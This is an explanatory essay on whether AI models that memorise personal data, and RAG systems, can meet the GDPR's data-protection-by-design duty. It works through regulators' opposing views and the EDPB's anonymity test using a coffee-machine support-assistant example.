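# Whether AI systems that memorise or embed personal data can meet Article 25 of the GDPR

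## What Article 25 requires and where AI systems hold personal data

Article 25 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) requires data protection by design and by default. Whoever decides why and how to process information about people must build protection for them into the processing from the start. This duty applies to AI systems that process personal data, just as it does to search engines and dentists' booking software, but regulators, lawyers and engineers disagree about whether anyone can fulfil it for AI systems.

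The difficulty is how a trained model holds what came from its training text. A customer database keeps a record for each customer. A clerk can look up the record, correct it or delete it, and then check that it has gone. Yeong, in *Nature of Data in Pre-Trained Large Language Models*, points out that legal duties such as accuracy, and rights such as correction and erasure, depend on data being stored and retrieved intact in this way. A language model consists mostly of a very large file of numbers, called weights, with no entry for any one person. Yet some models, given the right prompt, reproduce names, addresses or whole passages from their training text, a behaviour engineers call memorisation.

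A model can fall under the GDPR even if it contains no records. Article 2, reproduced in *CHAPTER I* from Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, covers all processing of personal data by automated means. Whether the data form part of a structured filing system matters only for manual files. Much therefore depends on whether the numbers in the model count as personal data and, if they do, on what the design has to achieve.

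### By design and by default

Article 25(1), on data protection by design, requires an organisation to adopt "appropriate technical and organisational measures" that put the data-protection principles into practice "in an effective manner". This duty applies both when the organisation decides how the processing will work and for as long as the processing runs. The organisation must take into account the state of the art, the cost, the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing, and the risks to people when it chooses its measures.

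The principles are in Article 5, and several bear directly on AI. Data minimisation means using no more personal data than the purpose requires, and storage limitation means keeping it no longer than necessary for that purpose. Purpose limitation restricts an organisation's use of data for purposes other than the one it was collected for. Accuracy means that the data is correct.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national regulators agree on common readings of the GDPR, says in its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020) that Article 25 prescribes no particular technology. A measure can be anything from an advanced technical solution to basic staff training, provided that it produces the intended result in the processing at hand and the organisation can demonstrate this. The duty first applies when an organisation decides how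 it will process data. The EDPB counts buying software and services as part of this stage, so a company choosing between two AI models must already consider Article 25. The duty then continues throughout the processing, and the organisation has to notice if a technical advance makes a safeguard inadequate. Article 25 requires measures to be effective, but it is disputed how much this demands when every available safeguard is incomplete.

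Article 25(2) requires data protection by default. Unless someone chooses otherwise, the system may process only the personal data needed for each specific purpose. This limit applies to the amount of data collected, the extent of the processing, the period of storage and the accessibility of the data. For a company with an AI assistant, these are mundane decisions, such as how many fields of a customer's complaint go into a training file, and whether a complaint sent in to get a machine repaired goes into training at all. The company also has to decide how long chat logs stay on the server and which staff can get an answer that draws on them. By default, the system must also not make personal data accessible to an indefinite number of people without the intervention of the person concerned.

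The EDPB's 2020 advice on defaults covers software in general, but two parts of it fit AI products closely. An organisation that uses off-the-shelf software should assess the software's risks and switch off any function that has no legal basis or does not fit the intended purpose. It should also have a routine procedure for deleting or anonymising personal data that it no longer needs for a given purpose.

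### Access, correction and erasure

Article 25(1) also requires safeguards that protect the rights of "data subjects", the GDPR's term for the people the data is about. Three of those rights matter most for models and search stores.

Article 15 gives a person the right to learn whether an organisation is processing data about her and, if so, to receive a copy, along with information such as the purposes, the recipients and the planned storage period. Article 16 lets her have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed. Article 17 lets her have data erased on certain grounds, for instance if the organisation no longer needs it, if she has withdrawn the consent the processing relied on, or if the processing was unlawful. The right to erasure has exceptions. A shop that must keep invoices for the tax authorities can refuse to delete hers, but that obligation doesn't justify keeping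 the chat in which she complained about the goods. The organisation normally has a month to respond to a request.

All of this is much easier for an organisation that planned for it. A company that never recorded which documents it used in each training run will find it hard to tell someone two years later whether it used hers.

### Who carries the duty, and for which data

Article 25 places its duty on the controller, which Article 4 defines as the person or body that determines the purposes and means of the processing. A processor handles personal data on a controller's behalf, as a hosting company does when it runs a customer's database on the customer's instructions. The controller remains responsible under Article 25 for what its processors do. Article 25 does not directly address producers, which make the products or services that others use for processing. Recital 78, in the GDPR's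 explanatory preamble, states only that producers "should be encouraged" to take data protection into account.

One firm can have more than one of these roles. *Data Protection and Large Language Models*, a chapter of a training course on an EU website, treats the firm that trains a language model as the likely controller for the personal data used in training. The firm is also a producer when it sells the model, and it may be a client's processor if it runs the model for that client on its own servers. As a result, according to the chapter, the provider can change the model but does not know each client's circumstances, and the client usually cannot change the model. In the chapter's example, a company that uses a commercial model for customer service could struggle to adjust how long the provider retains data.

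The duty applies to personal data, which is any information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person, whether the identification is direct or indirect. Separate pieces of information that together lead to one person are also personal data, according to the European Commission's *Definitions of “personal data” and “processing”*.

Pseudonymised data can be traced to a person only with additional information kept separately. For example, a company pseudonymises a file if it replaces each customer's name with a number, such as 48213, and keeps the list matching names to numbers in another system. According to the Commission, such data remains personal data if someone can use it to re-identify a person. The GDPR does not cover anonymous data, such as a count of complaints per month.

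The line between the last two depends on a practical test in Recital 26. The recital, as worded in VeraSafe's *Recital 26 Not applicable to anonymous data*, considers all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone, whether by the controller or by another person. The rest of the recital, available from activeMind.legal, adds the cost and time of identification and the technology available at the time. The same information can therefore change status if a cheaper way to identify people becomes available.

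Lawmakers are reconsidering the definition of personal data. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amendment under which data would not necessarily be personal just because someone could use it to identify an individual. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states' governments rejected that change in their negotiating position of October 2026. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, so the 2016 definition still applies.

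### From a support ticket to a set of weights

Suppose a company sells coffee machines online and runs an AI assistant to answer customers' questions. The assistant uses a base model, a general-purpose language model that another firm trained. The company adapted the model with 50,000 of its support tickets and connected it to a searchable store of two million text passages from manuals, tickets and e-mails. One customer, Anna, wrote three tickets last year about a leaking machine and gave her name, address and telephone number. She now asks what data the company holds on her and wants it deleted.

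If a model was trained on her words, software first cut them into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaced each with an identification number. Yeong gives the example of "Edward", which may become "ed" and "ward", fragments also used for "edit" and "forward". The table that matches fragments to numbers is the model's vocabulary, and he notes that it is the only part of the model that contains human-readable text. Each token also has a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts to reflect how the token is used. GPT-Legal, the model from which Yeong takes his figures, has 128,256 tokens with 4,096 numbers each. That makes about 525 million numbers, not counting the layers that do most of the processing.

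Training is a loop. Barberá (2025), in *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations*, an expert report for the EDPB that does not necessarily reflect its official position, goes through the steps. The model computes a probability for every token that might come next, and software compares this prediction with the token that actually follows in the training text. A loss function turns the error into a number. For a text with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the usual form is

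$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. If the model gave the right token a probability of 1%, that token adds about 4.6 to the loss; at 50% it adds only 0.7. The software then works out how much each weight contributed to the error (the gradient) and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. In the simplest version the update is $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, with $\eta$ a small step size. The loop runs for thousands or millions of rounds.

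One of Anna's sentences in the training data is: "Please send the new pump to Anna Keller, Lindenweg 14." Each training pass makes "Lindenweg" slightly more probable after "Anna Keller,". It does this by slightly adjusting a great many weights, and the model's file contains those weights but not the sentence itself. The adjustments are added to those from every other text, so no weight belongs to Anna alone. Usually no one could recover her sentence from the model. Sometimes, particularly when a text occurs many times in the training data, the combined adjustments enable the model to complete the sentence correctly.

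Fine-tuning runs the same loop again on an existing model with a smaller, more specific dataset, here the 50,000 tickets and the replies of the company's staff. The company can let the loop change all of the base model's weights, which produces a complete new version of the model, or it can leave those weights as they are and train a small add-on called an adapter.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a common kind of adapter. Consider a block of base weights $W$, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with almost 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves $W$ unchanged and trains two thin matrices, $B$ (4,096 by 8) and $A$ (8 by 4,096). The model then calculates with $W + BA$ in place of $W$. The two thin matrices have 65,536 numbers in total, about 0.4% of the original block. If the company used LoRA, whatever its tickets contributed is in a separate file, unless an engineer later merges the adapter into the base weights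 to make the assistant run faster.

### Embeddings and retrieval

The store of two million passages works differently, through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system looks up relevant text and gives it to the model together with the question. Germany's data protection authorities, who publish joint guidance as the DSK, describe the method in *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025).

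Preparation comes first. Software splits the documents into short passages. A second, usually smaller model, the embedding model, turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that two passages about leaking pumps get similar lists even if they share few words. The company saves these lists in a vector store, either with the passages themselves or with links to them. (Engineers also use the word "embedding" for the token vectors inside a language model. Those are part of the weights, and from here on the word means the embedding of a passage or other item in a store.)

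When a customer types a question, the same embedding model turns it into a vector. A search component, the retriever, compares this vector with the stored ones and picks the nearest. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, $q \cdot p / (\lVert q \rVert \lVert p \rVert)$, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The system sends the question and the text of the passages they represent to the language model, which uses them to write an answer. In the DSK's scenario, the facts should come from the documents and the language model should supply only the language, although the DSK concedes that facts the model learned in training can still appear in the output.

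None of this changes the model's weights, and the system assembles the bundle afresh for each question. The DSK therefore considers the information in the store easy to update, delete and disclose, unlike what a model has learned in training. It also advises controllers to remove or anonymise any personal data the purpose does not require before splitting the documents. The coffee-machine company, for example, might keep the description of the leak and drop the name and address.

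### Where Anna's data may sit

Barberá draws a distinction between a model and an AI system, which is the model together with its interface, data stores and other components. She regards the system as the riskier of the two because of everything that surrounds the model. Anna's request is addressed to the company, which is the controller for the assistant, and it concerns the whole system. Her data may be in any of these places:

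- The training files. The company's helpdesk software has the three original tickets, and the fine-tuning project made copies: an export, a cleaned version, a tokenised version, perhaps a portion that the engineers set aside for testing. A search for her name will find her in the readable copies but not in the tokenised one, which consists of identification numbers.
- The base weights. If Anna once posted in a coffee forum, or a local newspaper wrote about her, that text may have been in the other firm's training data. The coffee-machine company has never seen that data and has no list of the people in it.
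- The adapter, which the company trained on her tickets, possibly with several passes over each. It is a small file, and the company controls it.
- The vectors. At 1,024 numbers per passage, a plausible size, the store has about two billion numbers. Those for Anna's tickets have her name attached only if somebody thought to save a customer number beside each one. How much of a passage an outsider could reconstruct from its vector is a separate and disputed matter.
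- The stored passages. These are ordinary text, and searchable, but the splitting causes trouble. If the software cuts every ticket after a fixed number of characters, Anna's name may end up in one passage and her complaint in the next, where she is just "the customer". A search for "Anna Keller" misses the second passage, which is still about her.
- The logs, which record her conversations with the assistant. *RAG-Systeme* (2025), a set of slides from a German regulator, warns that the system logs a query even when it gives no answer. Logs may also include the bundles that the retriever assembled, so another customer's question about a leaking pump can copy a passage of Anna's into a log under that customer's name. Ratings and corrections from users are often in the logs too, and developers may feed them into the next round of training.
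- The backups. The company, its hosting provider and perhaps the base model's provider keep older copies of most of the above, including adapters that the company has since replaced and earlier states of the vector store. If the company deletes Anna everywhere else and then restores last month's backup after a server failure, she is back.

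## The view that a trained model holds no personal data

If a language model's weights contain no personal data, Anna has no claim on them and the coffee-machine company has nothing in them to delete. Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, took that position in July 2024. The HmbBfDI's *Discussion Paper* has three theses:

1. Storing a large language model is not processing in the GDPR's sense, because the model holds no personal data.
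2. The rights of access, correction and erasure therefore don't apply to the model, although they do apply to what goes into and comes out of the AI system around it.
3. Training on personal data must comply with the GDPR, but a violation during training does not make later use of the model unlawful.

The EDPB (2024) has since taken the contrary view that models trained on personal data cannot count as anonymous in all cases.

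### Fragments and frequencies

The HmbBfDI bases its argument on tokens, using the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" (Mia Müller has lied). A typical tokeniser cuts this into "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "hat", "gel", "ogen" and a full stop. None of these tokens is specific to her. For example, "ogen" also ends "personenbezogen", the German word for "personal" in "personal data". Training adds the information that, in some contexts, "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does ("Mühe" means effort). The authority regards this as a fact about German, not about Mia Müller. It concludes that training turns personal data into abstract numbers that no longer refer to individuals. It also argues that nobody can reconstruct the full training set from these numbers, and that the model generates each output anew instead of looking it up.

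Yeong, who heads the Singapore Academy of Law, reaches the same conclusion by a slightly different argument. A model's vocabulary may contain the whole word "Coleman", but nothing there connects it to the tennis player Coleman Wong or to Coleman Street, where the academy has its office. Yeong treats personal data as a collection of data points associated with a person, and he argues that the model does not store the association.

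Yeong also concedes that ChatGPT can give the address of Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, as 38 Oxley Road without searching the web, because the name and address appeared together so often in the training data. He calls this reproduction rather than retrieval and points out that it is often inexact. But a high probability of "38 Oxley Road" after a question about Lee's home is an association between a man and his address. The vocabulary doesn't contain that association, so it must be elsewhere in the weights. An ordinary text file also consists of bytes that single out nobody, so the point about fragments doesn't show that a model holds no personal data without a legal premise about which associations count.

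### The court rulings

Personal data must relate to a person, and that person must be identifiable. For both conditions, the HmbBfDI relies on rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, while acknowledging that the court has not yet ruled on language models. On the first condition it draws on these cases:

| Ruling | Information at issue | Link to a person, as the HmbBfDI sees it |
|---|---|---|
| *YS* (2014) | Legal memo on a residence application | Describes the applicant's nationality, family status or job |
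| *Breyer* (2016) | IP address | Connects online activity to a person through a device |
| *Nowak* (2017) | Exam answers and the examiner's notes | Serve to assess one candidate's competence |
| *Gesamtverband Autoteile-Handel* (2023) | Vehicle identification number | Identifies a vehicle and, indirectly, its owner |
| *IAB Europe* (2024) | Character string encoding a web user's consent choices | Conveys that user's preferences to advertisers |

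The authority argues that in each case the information stands in for a particular person, or for that person's characteristics or property, and that its function is a targeted association. In its view, a token such as "ller" has no such function, and neither do the numbers that relate it to other tokens. If so, the weights fail the first condition, and there is no need to consider what means of identification are available. Most of the technical evidence about extraction is then irrelevant to the legal question.

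This step is also the most open to challenge. All five rulings found personal data, and the HmbBfDI infers from them a limit that the court did not state. In *Nowak* the court held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. A targeted function concerns purpose, so information without one could still relate to a person through its content.

The HmbBfDI also responds to cases in which researchers did extract training data from a model. It argues that a plausible personal detail in an answer may match the training data by coincidence, and that ruling this out requires the training data, which outsiders seldom have. *Breyer* excludes means of identification that the law prohibits or that take disproportionate time, cost and labour, and the HmbBfDI thinks attacks on models may fall under both exclusions. One team put the cost of an attack at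 $200, but the HmbBfDI replies that this covered only the queries, not the expertise, the working time or the comparison with nine terabytes of text. Anyone who deliberately defeats a developer's safeguards may also commit an offence under section 202a of the German Criminal Code, on unauthorised access to data.

These obstacles apply to outsiders, but Recital 26 also covers the means available to the controller. A developer has its training data and can query its own model without anyone's permission. The coffee-machine company still has its 50,000 tickets and could check the adapter's answers against them in an afternoon.

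### The Danish statistical report

Denmark's authority, Datatilsynet, took a similar position before Hamburg did, in guidance from October 2023. It compared a model to a statistical report that contains only conclusions and aggregate figures. Both result from processing personal data, but Datatilsynet's clear starting point was that neither is itself personal data. Kammeradvokaten's *Notat vedrørende AI-modellers anonymitet og statslige dataanvarliges databeskyttelsesretlige forpligtelser* (2025), a memo by the Danish state's legal adviser, quotes this reasoning at length.

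Datatilsynet applied this view to the municipality of Sønderborg in January 2024. Several municipalities had jointly developed language models to find names, identity numbers and other confidential details in case files, so that officials could remove them before releasing documents. The training data came from municipal websites and included employees' names, e-mail addresses and telephone numbers. Sønderborg wanted to publish the base model, and Datatilsynet found that data protection law did not in principle apply to publishing it.

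The comparison with a statistical report suits this tool, whose job was to recognise names in documents that an official gave it, better than it suits a chatbot that answers questions about people. Datatilsynet also warned that a successful attack that re-identified people from the training data could be a personal data breach. It told Sønderborg to secure the model or take it offline if it learned of such attacks. Under Article 4, a breach involves personal data that someone has transmitted, stored or otherwise processed. A defender of this view can answer that the breach concerns the training data, for which the municipality was responsible anyway, but the attacker in this scenario has access only to the model.

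### What is left of Article 25

Article 25 still covers a lot on this view. The HmbBfDI advises organisations to use as little personal data as possible in fine-tuning and to prefer synthetic (artificially generated) data where suitable. It links this advice to Article 25(1). It also says that organisations running a model should use the developer's safeguards against extraction and add their own, such as filters, although it doubts that extractable records are personal data. Organisations using an outside provider's model should check that the provider has protective measures and settle who is responsible for what before they start.

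For the coffee-machine company, the duty would cover the exported tickets, customers' prompts, the assistant's answers, the logs and the searchable store. Anna can ask the company for access to her data in all of these, and ask it to correct or erase that data. If the assistant gives her address to another customer, that answer is personal data and the company has to deal with it.

The HmbBfDI holds, however, that the principles in Article 5, accuracy in particular, do not apply to a language model itself. On this view, the adapter would have no storage limit either, so the company could go on using it for years after it had to delete the tickets used to train it. If Anna's valid erasure request arrives the day before fine-tuning, the company must remove her tickets from the training file. If it arrives the day after, the company must still delete the tickets but can leave the adapter as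 it is. Almost all the design work on the model therefore comes before training.

This view makes Article 25 much easier to fulfil, since engineers can meet all its remaining requirements. datenrecht.ch's *Take-Aways (AI)*, a Swiss legal commentary, found the theses largely well founded but raised the possibility that fear of a de facto ban on language models had helped to inspire them. It suggested that exceptions to the data protection rules would be the right answer to that problem.

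### Using an unlawfully trained model

The third thesis covers a company that deploys another firm's model and later learns that the firm trained it on personal data without a legal basis. According to the HmbBfDI, only the developer is responsible for the violation, and the company may continue to use the model. This follows from the first thesis, because if the model contains no personal data, the company never received any unlawfully processed data.

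The example involves two separate firms, but the thesis as worded would also let a developer that broke the law in training keep its own model in service. The developer would still face fines of up to 4% of worldwide annual turnover for the training, and a defender can say that the training is what should be punished. Critics will answer that a firm with a valuable enough model might pay the fine and carry on. The thesis also has no support apart from the claim that the weights contain no personal data. If they contain even a little, whoever runs the model is processing data with an unlawful origin.

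### A birth date, a voice and a compressed file

Suppose a public chatbot gives the correct birth date of a certain bookkeeper in Graz, a private person, every time anyone asks for it in plain words. Coincidence is unlikely, because 80 years contain about 29,000 possible dates. The users do not attack the model or break any law, and the bookkeeper can check the answer against her passport without seeing any training data. The HmbBfDI's second defence therefore fails here, which leaves only the claim that the weights do not relate to her.

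Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, offers a way to test that claim. He inserts true and false values into the same sentence about a person and calculates the model's loss for each version, written NLL (negative log-likelihood). The score for a person $h$ and a value $v$ is

$$s(h,v) = \big[\mathrm{NLL}(h_0,v) - \mathrm{NLL}(h,v)\big] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde h}\big[\mathrm{NLL}(h_0,v) - \mathrm{NLL}(\tilde h,v)\big],$$

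where $h_0$ is a generic subject such as "This person", $\tilde h$ runs over people with similar names, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of that correction. The first bracket measures how much the person's name raises the probability of the value. The second removes the part that a similar name would have contributed. If the true value ranks first, Staufer treats the model as having learned the fact. In tests on 200 people and 15 models, memorisation increased with a person's presence on the web and with the size of the model, so a minister is a likelier case than a bookkeeper. Still, if her name pulls up her own date of birth and similar names don't, the weights contain more than patterns of German.

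Defenders of this view reply that the chatbot's answer is personal data, so she can demand its correction or erasure from whoever operates the chatbot and would gain little from a right over the model's weights. This is reasonable when the operator controls all access to the model, but it is weak when anyone can download the weights and run them without the operator's filters. Kammeradvokaten also rejects the premise that the model holds no personal data. It argues that information divided into tokens and probabilities is still personal data if the system can, with high probability, reassemble it into information about a particular person.

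A model fine-tuned on one person's voice raises a different problem for this view. Both authorities rely on aggregation, but here the fine-tuning data comes from a single speaker, so any statistics drawn from it are about her. The model's whole function is to sound like her, which is as targeted an association as any in the court's rulings. Defenders can concede this case, because the HmbBfDI wrote only about language models. The EDPB's anonymity test similarly considers only models that are not designed to hold personal data, as Schulz (2025) notes in a lawyer's overview of the EDPB's opinion.

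The concession weakens this view, however, because a voice model also consists of weights that mean nothing individually. The numerical form therefore can't be what keeps personal data out. Whether a model holds personal data depends on how much its weights convey about one person. Many cases fall between the voice model and a general language model, such as an adapter trained on one doctor's letters, or on 50,000 tickets of which three are Anna's.

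A company's customer list is still personal data after it has been zipped. The compression program replaces repeated strings with pointers to an earlier occurrence and gives common symbols short codes, so "Keller" may be written out only once for a dozen customers. The file is unreadable without the right software, and a text search for "Anna Keller" will probably find nothing. Neither shared fragments nor unreadability, therefore, can be enough to take a file outside the GDPR.

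The HmbBfDI distinguishes a trained model from encrypted data. Encryption maps each plaintext to exactly one ciphertext and back, so the right key restores everything, whereas no key restores a model's training data. A model differs from a zip file in the same way, since a zip file also unpacks without loss. The ratio of training data to weights supports this distinction. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, and the smaller version that the authority mentions has 8 billion weights. That is nearly 2,000 tokens for each weight, so the model cannot have kept more than a small part of its training data.

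The view is harder to defend when a model is compared to a photograph saved as a JPEG. The format permanently discards detail, but a recognisable picture of Anna is still personal data. A file can therefore hold personal data even if the original cannot be fully recovered from it. A defender could reply that a JPEG yields the same picture every time, whereas a model's answers vary and are often wrong. That is true for most of the training data about most people, but the model reliably gives the bookkeeper's correct birth date.

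### Where the two authorities stand now

Hamburg has distanced itself from its theses but has not disowned them. According to the HmbBfDI's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2024* (2025), the paper was meant to prompt an open debate and soon did so worldwide. A year later, the authority wrote in its *34. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz* (2026) that the EDPB's opinion, which it had helped to draft, replaces the impulse of the Hamburg theses and that it now applies the opinion's requirements.

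The change is largest for unlawfully trained models. The HmbBfDI now accepts that using such a model, unless it is anonymous, requires a balancing of interests that takes account of the safeguards in place. Deployers must also show that they have looked into whether the training was lawful. The authority adds that this is hardly possible in practice for large language models, because their training data comes mostly from freely available internet sources that nobody can fully document.

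The authority's supervision has stayed close to the 2024 paper. In October 2025 it finished auditing LLMoin, a chatbot for the city's administration, against the EDPB's opinion. LLMoin handles objections, corrections and erasures outside the model, using a list of blocked entries and a component that sorts requests by what the user wants. The authority found the safeguards against extraction sufficient, given that only a limited group of staff uses the system.

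Datatilsynet had apparently not changed its position by October 2025, when Kammeradvokaten, the Danish state's legal adviser, still cited the Sønderborg opinion as the authority's practice. Kammeradvokaten itself no longer considers the opinion sufficient. It accepts the comparison with a statistical report as a starting point for AI models in general, but not for large language models, because their weights can demonstrably reproduce personal data. It advised Danish ministries that the courts would most likely find personal data in the models behind Microsoft 365 Copilot.

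## The view that each model must be judged on evidence

The test that Hamburg now applies comes from the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). In September 2024 Ireland's regulator asked the EDPB whether a finished model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data, and pointed out that the national authorities had no common position. The EDPB answered in December that such models are not always anonymous, but it did not hold that they all contain personal data. Regulators must decide model by model, and an organisation that claims its model is anonymous must supply the evidence.

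### The anonymity test

In paragraph 31 the EDPB explains that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters as mathematical objects. These may look nothing like the training text but still retain its information. If anyone can extract that information with means reasonably likely to be used, the model is not anonymous.

This approach avoids the argument about word fragments, because the EDPB considers what people can recover from the weights together, not whether any one weight refers to Anna. The EDPB adds that the personal data a model yields may be inaccurate, because the model inferred it statistically. An assistant that gives Anna's house number as 16 instead of 14 may therefore still be giving out personal data about her. The EDPB treats recoverability as enough, but doesn't reply to Hamburg's reading of the court rulings, under which information must have a targeted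 association with a person.

Some models fail without testing, because their purpose is to provide personal data from the training set. The voice model is one example, and another would be a version of the coffee-machine assistant that the company had fine-tuned to remember each customer's past repairs.

For all other models, paragraph 43 sets two conditions. The likelihood of extracting personal data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Both conditions apply "for any data subject" in the training data. The EDPB puts this in words, but it can be written as

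$$\max_{i}\;\max_{m \in M}\; p_i(m) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $p_i(m)$ is the chance that means $m$ yields personal data about person $i$, $M$ is the set of means reasonably likely to be used, and $\varepsilon$ is the highest chance that still counts as insignificant.

The test is strict because it takes the maximum over people. Suppose the 50,000 tickets came from 30,000 customers and the adapter reveals the addresses of three of them. That is one customer in 10,000, but the adapter still fails. Repeated attempts also raise the risk. If a single query has a 0.1% chance of producing Anna's address, someone who sends 1,000 independent queries has a chance of $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%, of getting it at least once.

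The EDPB considers the cost, time and technology mentioned in Recital 26, as well as the training data, the model, the context of its release and what else the person trying to identify someone already knows. It wants regulators to consider whether the controller, other people, or people who were never meant to have access could identify someone. If the adapter's output mentions "the customer in Lindenweg with the leaking pump", a stranger may be unable to identify Anna, but the company can find her in its ticket file within a minute.

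### What the developer has to show

Paragraphs 49 to 58 list evidence that a regulator may examine. The list is neither complete nor binding, and no single item decides the matter.

| Evidence | What a regulator looks at | For the company's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of sources | Selection criteria, relevance to the purpose, exclusion of unsuitable sources | Whether the company needed real complaints, or could have used manuals and standard replies |
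| Data preparation | Use of anonymous or pseudonymised data, reasons for not using it, filtering | Whether someone removed names, addresses and telephone numbers first |
| Training method | Steps against overfitting (learning the examples themselves instead of general patterns), differential privacy | How many passes the training made over each ticket |
| Output measures | Anything that makes queries less likely to return training data | A filter that blocks addresses |
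| Attack testing | Scope, frequency, quantity and quality of the tests | Prompts that start like a real ticket, with a check of the answers against the originals |
| Documentation | Risk assessments, the data protection officer's advice, audits, test reports | A file that someone outside the project could follow |

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for consultation, give more detail on sources. The EDPB warns that output measures may be ineffective against a person who has the model's weights.

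The documentation may include an analysis of the ratio of training data to weights. Llama 3 had nearly 2,000 training tokens per weight, which supported Hamburg's case. The adapter's ratio looks much worse. If a ticket averages 200 tokens, the 50,000 tickets contain 10 million tokens. A LoRA adapter for 100 blocks of the size described earlier has about 6.6 million weights. That is about 1.5 tokens per weight, which leaves far more room to memorise individual tickets.

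Attack tests should cover several methods, such as regurgitation, where testers try to make the model repeat its training text, and membership inference, where they try to establish whether a certain person's data was in the training set. In paragraph 55 the EDPB cautions that passing tests against well-known attacks proves resistance only to those attacks. Blocking one attack does not block others that extract data in a different way. The company's engineers might ask the assistant for customers' addresses 5,000 times and get none, yet fail to discover that it completes a ticket when someone types the first half.

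If a regulator cannot confirm from the documentation that the measures were effective, it may find that the controller has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if the measures did work.

The amount of testing needed also depends on who can reach the model. If the company runs the adapter on its own server for twelve service staff, there are few possible attackers and it can log what they do. If it publishes the adapter, anyone can try any attack on the weights, and the company cannot recall the copies when somebody discovers a better method. A regulator could therefore accept the adapter on the server and reject the same file on a public site. Hamburg's audit of LLMoin relied partly on limits on access. But an internal model does not pass automatically, because the EDPB also considers direct access to the weights and unintended disclosure, such as a leak.

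### The French method

The opinion is addressed to regulators. France's data protection authority, the CNIL (2025), finalised recommendations for developers the following July. The English version of its *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) shows how an assessment might work in practice.

It begins with warning signs, which include names or exact dates of birth in the training data, rare or duplicated records, many weights relative to the amount of data, fine-tuning on personal data, and successful attacks on similar models. One sign can be enough to make attack tests necessary, and tests may still be needed when there are none. The company's adapter shows at least three, since the tickets contain names, Anna's address appears in three of them, and the adapter was fine-tuned on personal data.

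Models other than chatbots can also reveal personal data. The CNIL gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer from patients' location, medical history and habits. Few of the patients come from certain areas, so their records stand out, and an attacker might use the model's scores to learn whether they have the disease. The CNIL considers the presence of such unusual records enough on its own to require testing.

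The CNIL recommends starting with easy attacks and moving on to harder ones. In its example, a hospital fine-tunes a language model trained on public text, using pseudonymised medical reports. Simple queries extract personal data from the public text. The hospital can stop testing there and assume that the medical reports are just as easy to extract, or it can try harder attacks to find out how exposed they are. The level of exposure it finds or assumes affects how strong its safeguards have to be.

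The CNIL also says that even if a model fails the test, use of an AI system containing it may fall outside the GDPR. This applies if no user, even a malicious one, can reach or copy the model, and attack tests show that the likelihood of extracting personal data through the system is insignificant. The CNIL requires the tests in this case and recommends that the provider share enough documentation for users to check the claim. If the coffee-machine company rents access over the internet, this could settle whether the GDPR applies to its use of the base model. The firm that holds the weights would keep its duties, which is sensible because it can change the model and the company can't. The company would still be responsible for the customer data it sends to the system and for any adapter it holds.

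A finding that a model is anonymous can stop being valid as attacks improve, so the CNIL tells providers to recheck their analysis over time. It also tells them to treat a successful extraction as a possible data breach and to report it within 72 hours if it is likely to put people at risk. A provider that did a proper analysis and could not have foreseen a new attack may escape liability, but the CNIL may still require it to retrain or withdraw the model.

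### Unlawfully trained models

Hamburg's third thesis was that a violation in training does not make later use of the model unlawful. The EDPB accepts this only if the model is anonymous. It describes three scenarios:

- **The developer uses its own model, which still contains personal data.** The regulator has to examine whether training and use have separate purposes and how far the missing legal basis affects the use. If the developer relies on legitimate interests, a legal basis that requires weighing its interests against those of the people concerned, the unlawful training counts in that weighing.
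- **Another organisation deploys such a model.** It must make an appropriate check of the model's origin, including where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. The depth of the check depends on the risk. A high-risk AI system comes with a declaration, required by the EU's AI Act, that it complies with data protection law, but the EDPB does not regard that as conclusive.
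- **The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone deploys it.** The GDPR then does not apply to the operation of the model, so the earlier violation should not affect it. Personal data that users later enter is covered in the normal way. A bare assertion of anonymity isn't enough.

In all three scenarios the regulator can act against the training. It can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing or order the deletion of some of the data. If partial deletion is impossible, it can order the deletion of the whole dataset or of the model, provided that doing so is proportionate. A company that has built its customer service on someone else's model therefore has a practical reason, as well as a legal duty, to ask how the model was trained.

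### No number for "insignificant"

The EDPB asks for measurements of the likelihood of re-identification but sets no threshold, so $\varepsilon$ in the formula above is unknown. Two developers could both find that one prompt in 100,000 returns somebody's telephone number and draw opposite conclusions about whether the likelihood is "insignificant". That word comes from the Court of Justice's judgment in *Breyer*, which also gives no figure. Lawyers are used to such standards, but this one is little help to an engineer deciding whether to spend another month on testing.

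A number alone would not solve the problem, because the test would also need a defined set of attacks and a limit on attempts. Testing also cannot show that the likelihood is zero. If 10,000 prompts return no personal data, the usual statistical bound (three divided by the number of trials, at 95% confidence) still allows a true rate of up to 0.03%, or up to 300 leaks over a million customer questions. The bound holds only if the test prompts resemble real use, so it does not cover an attacker's prompts.

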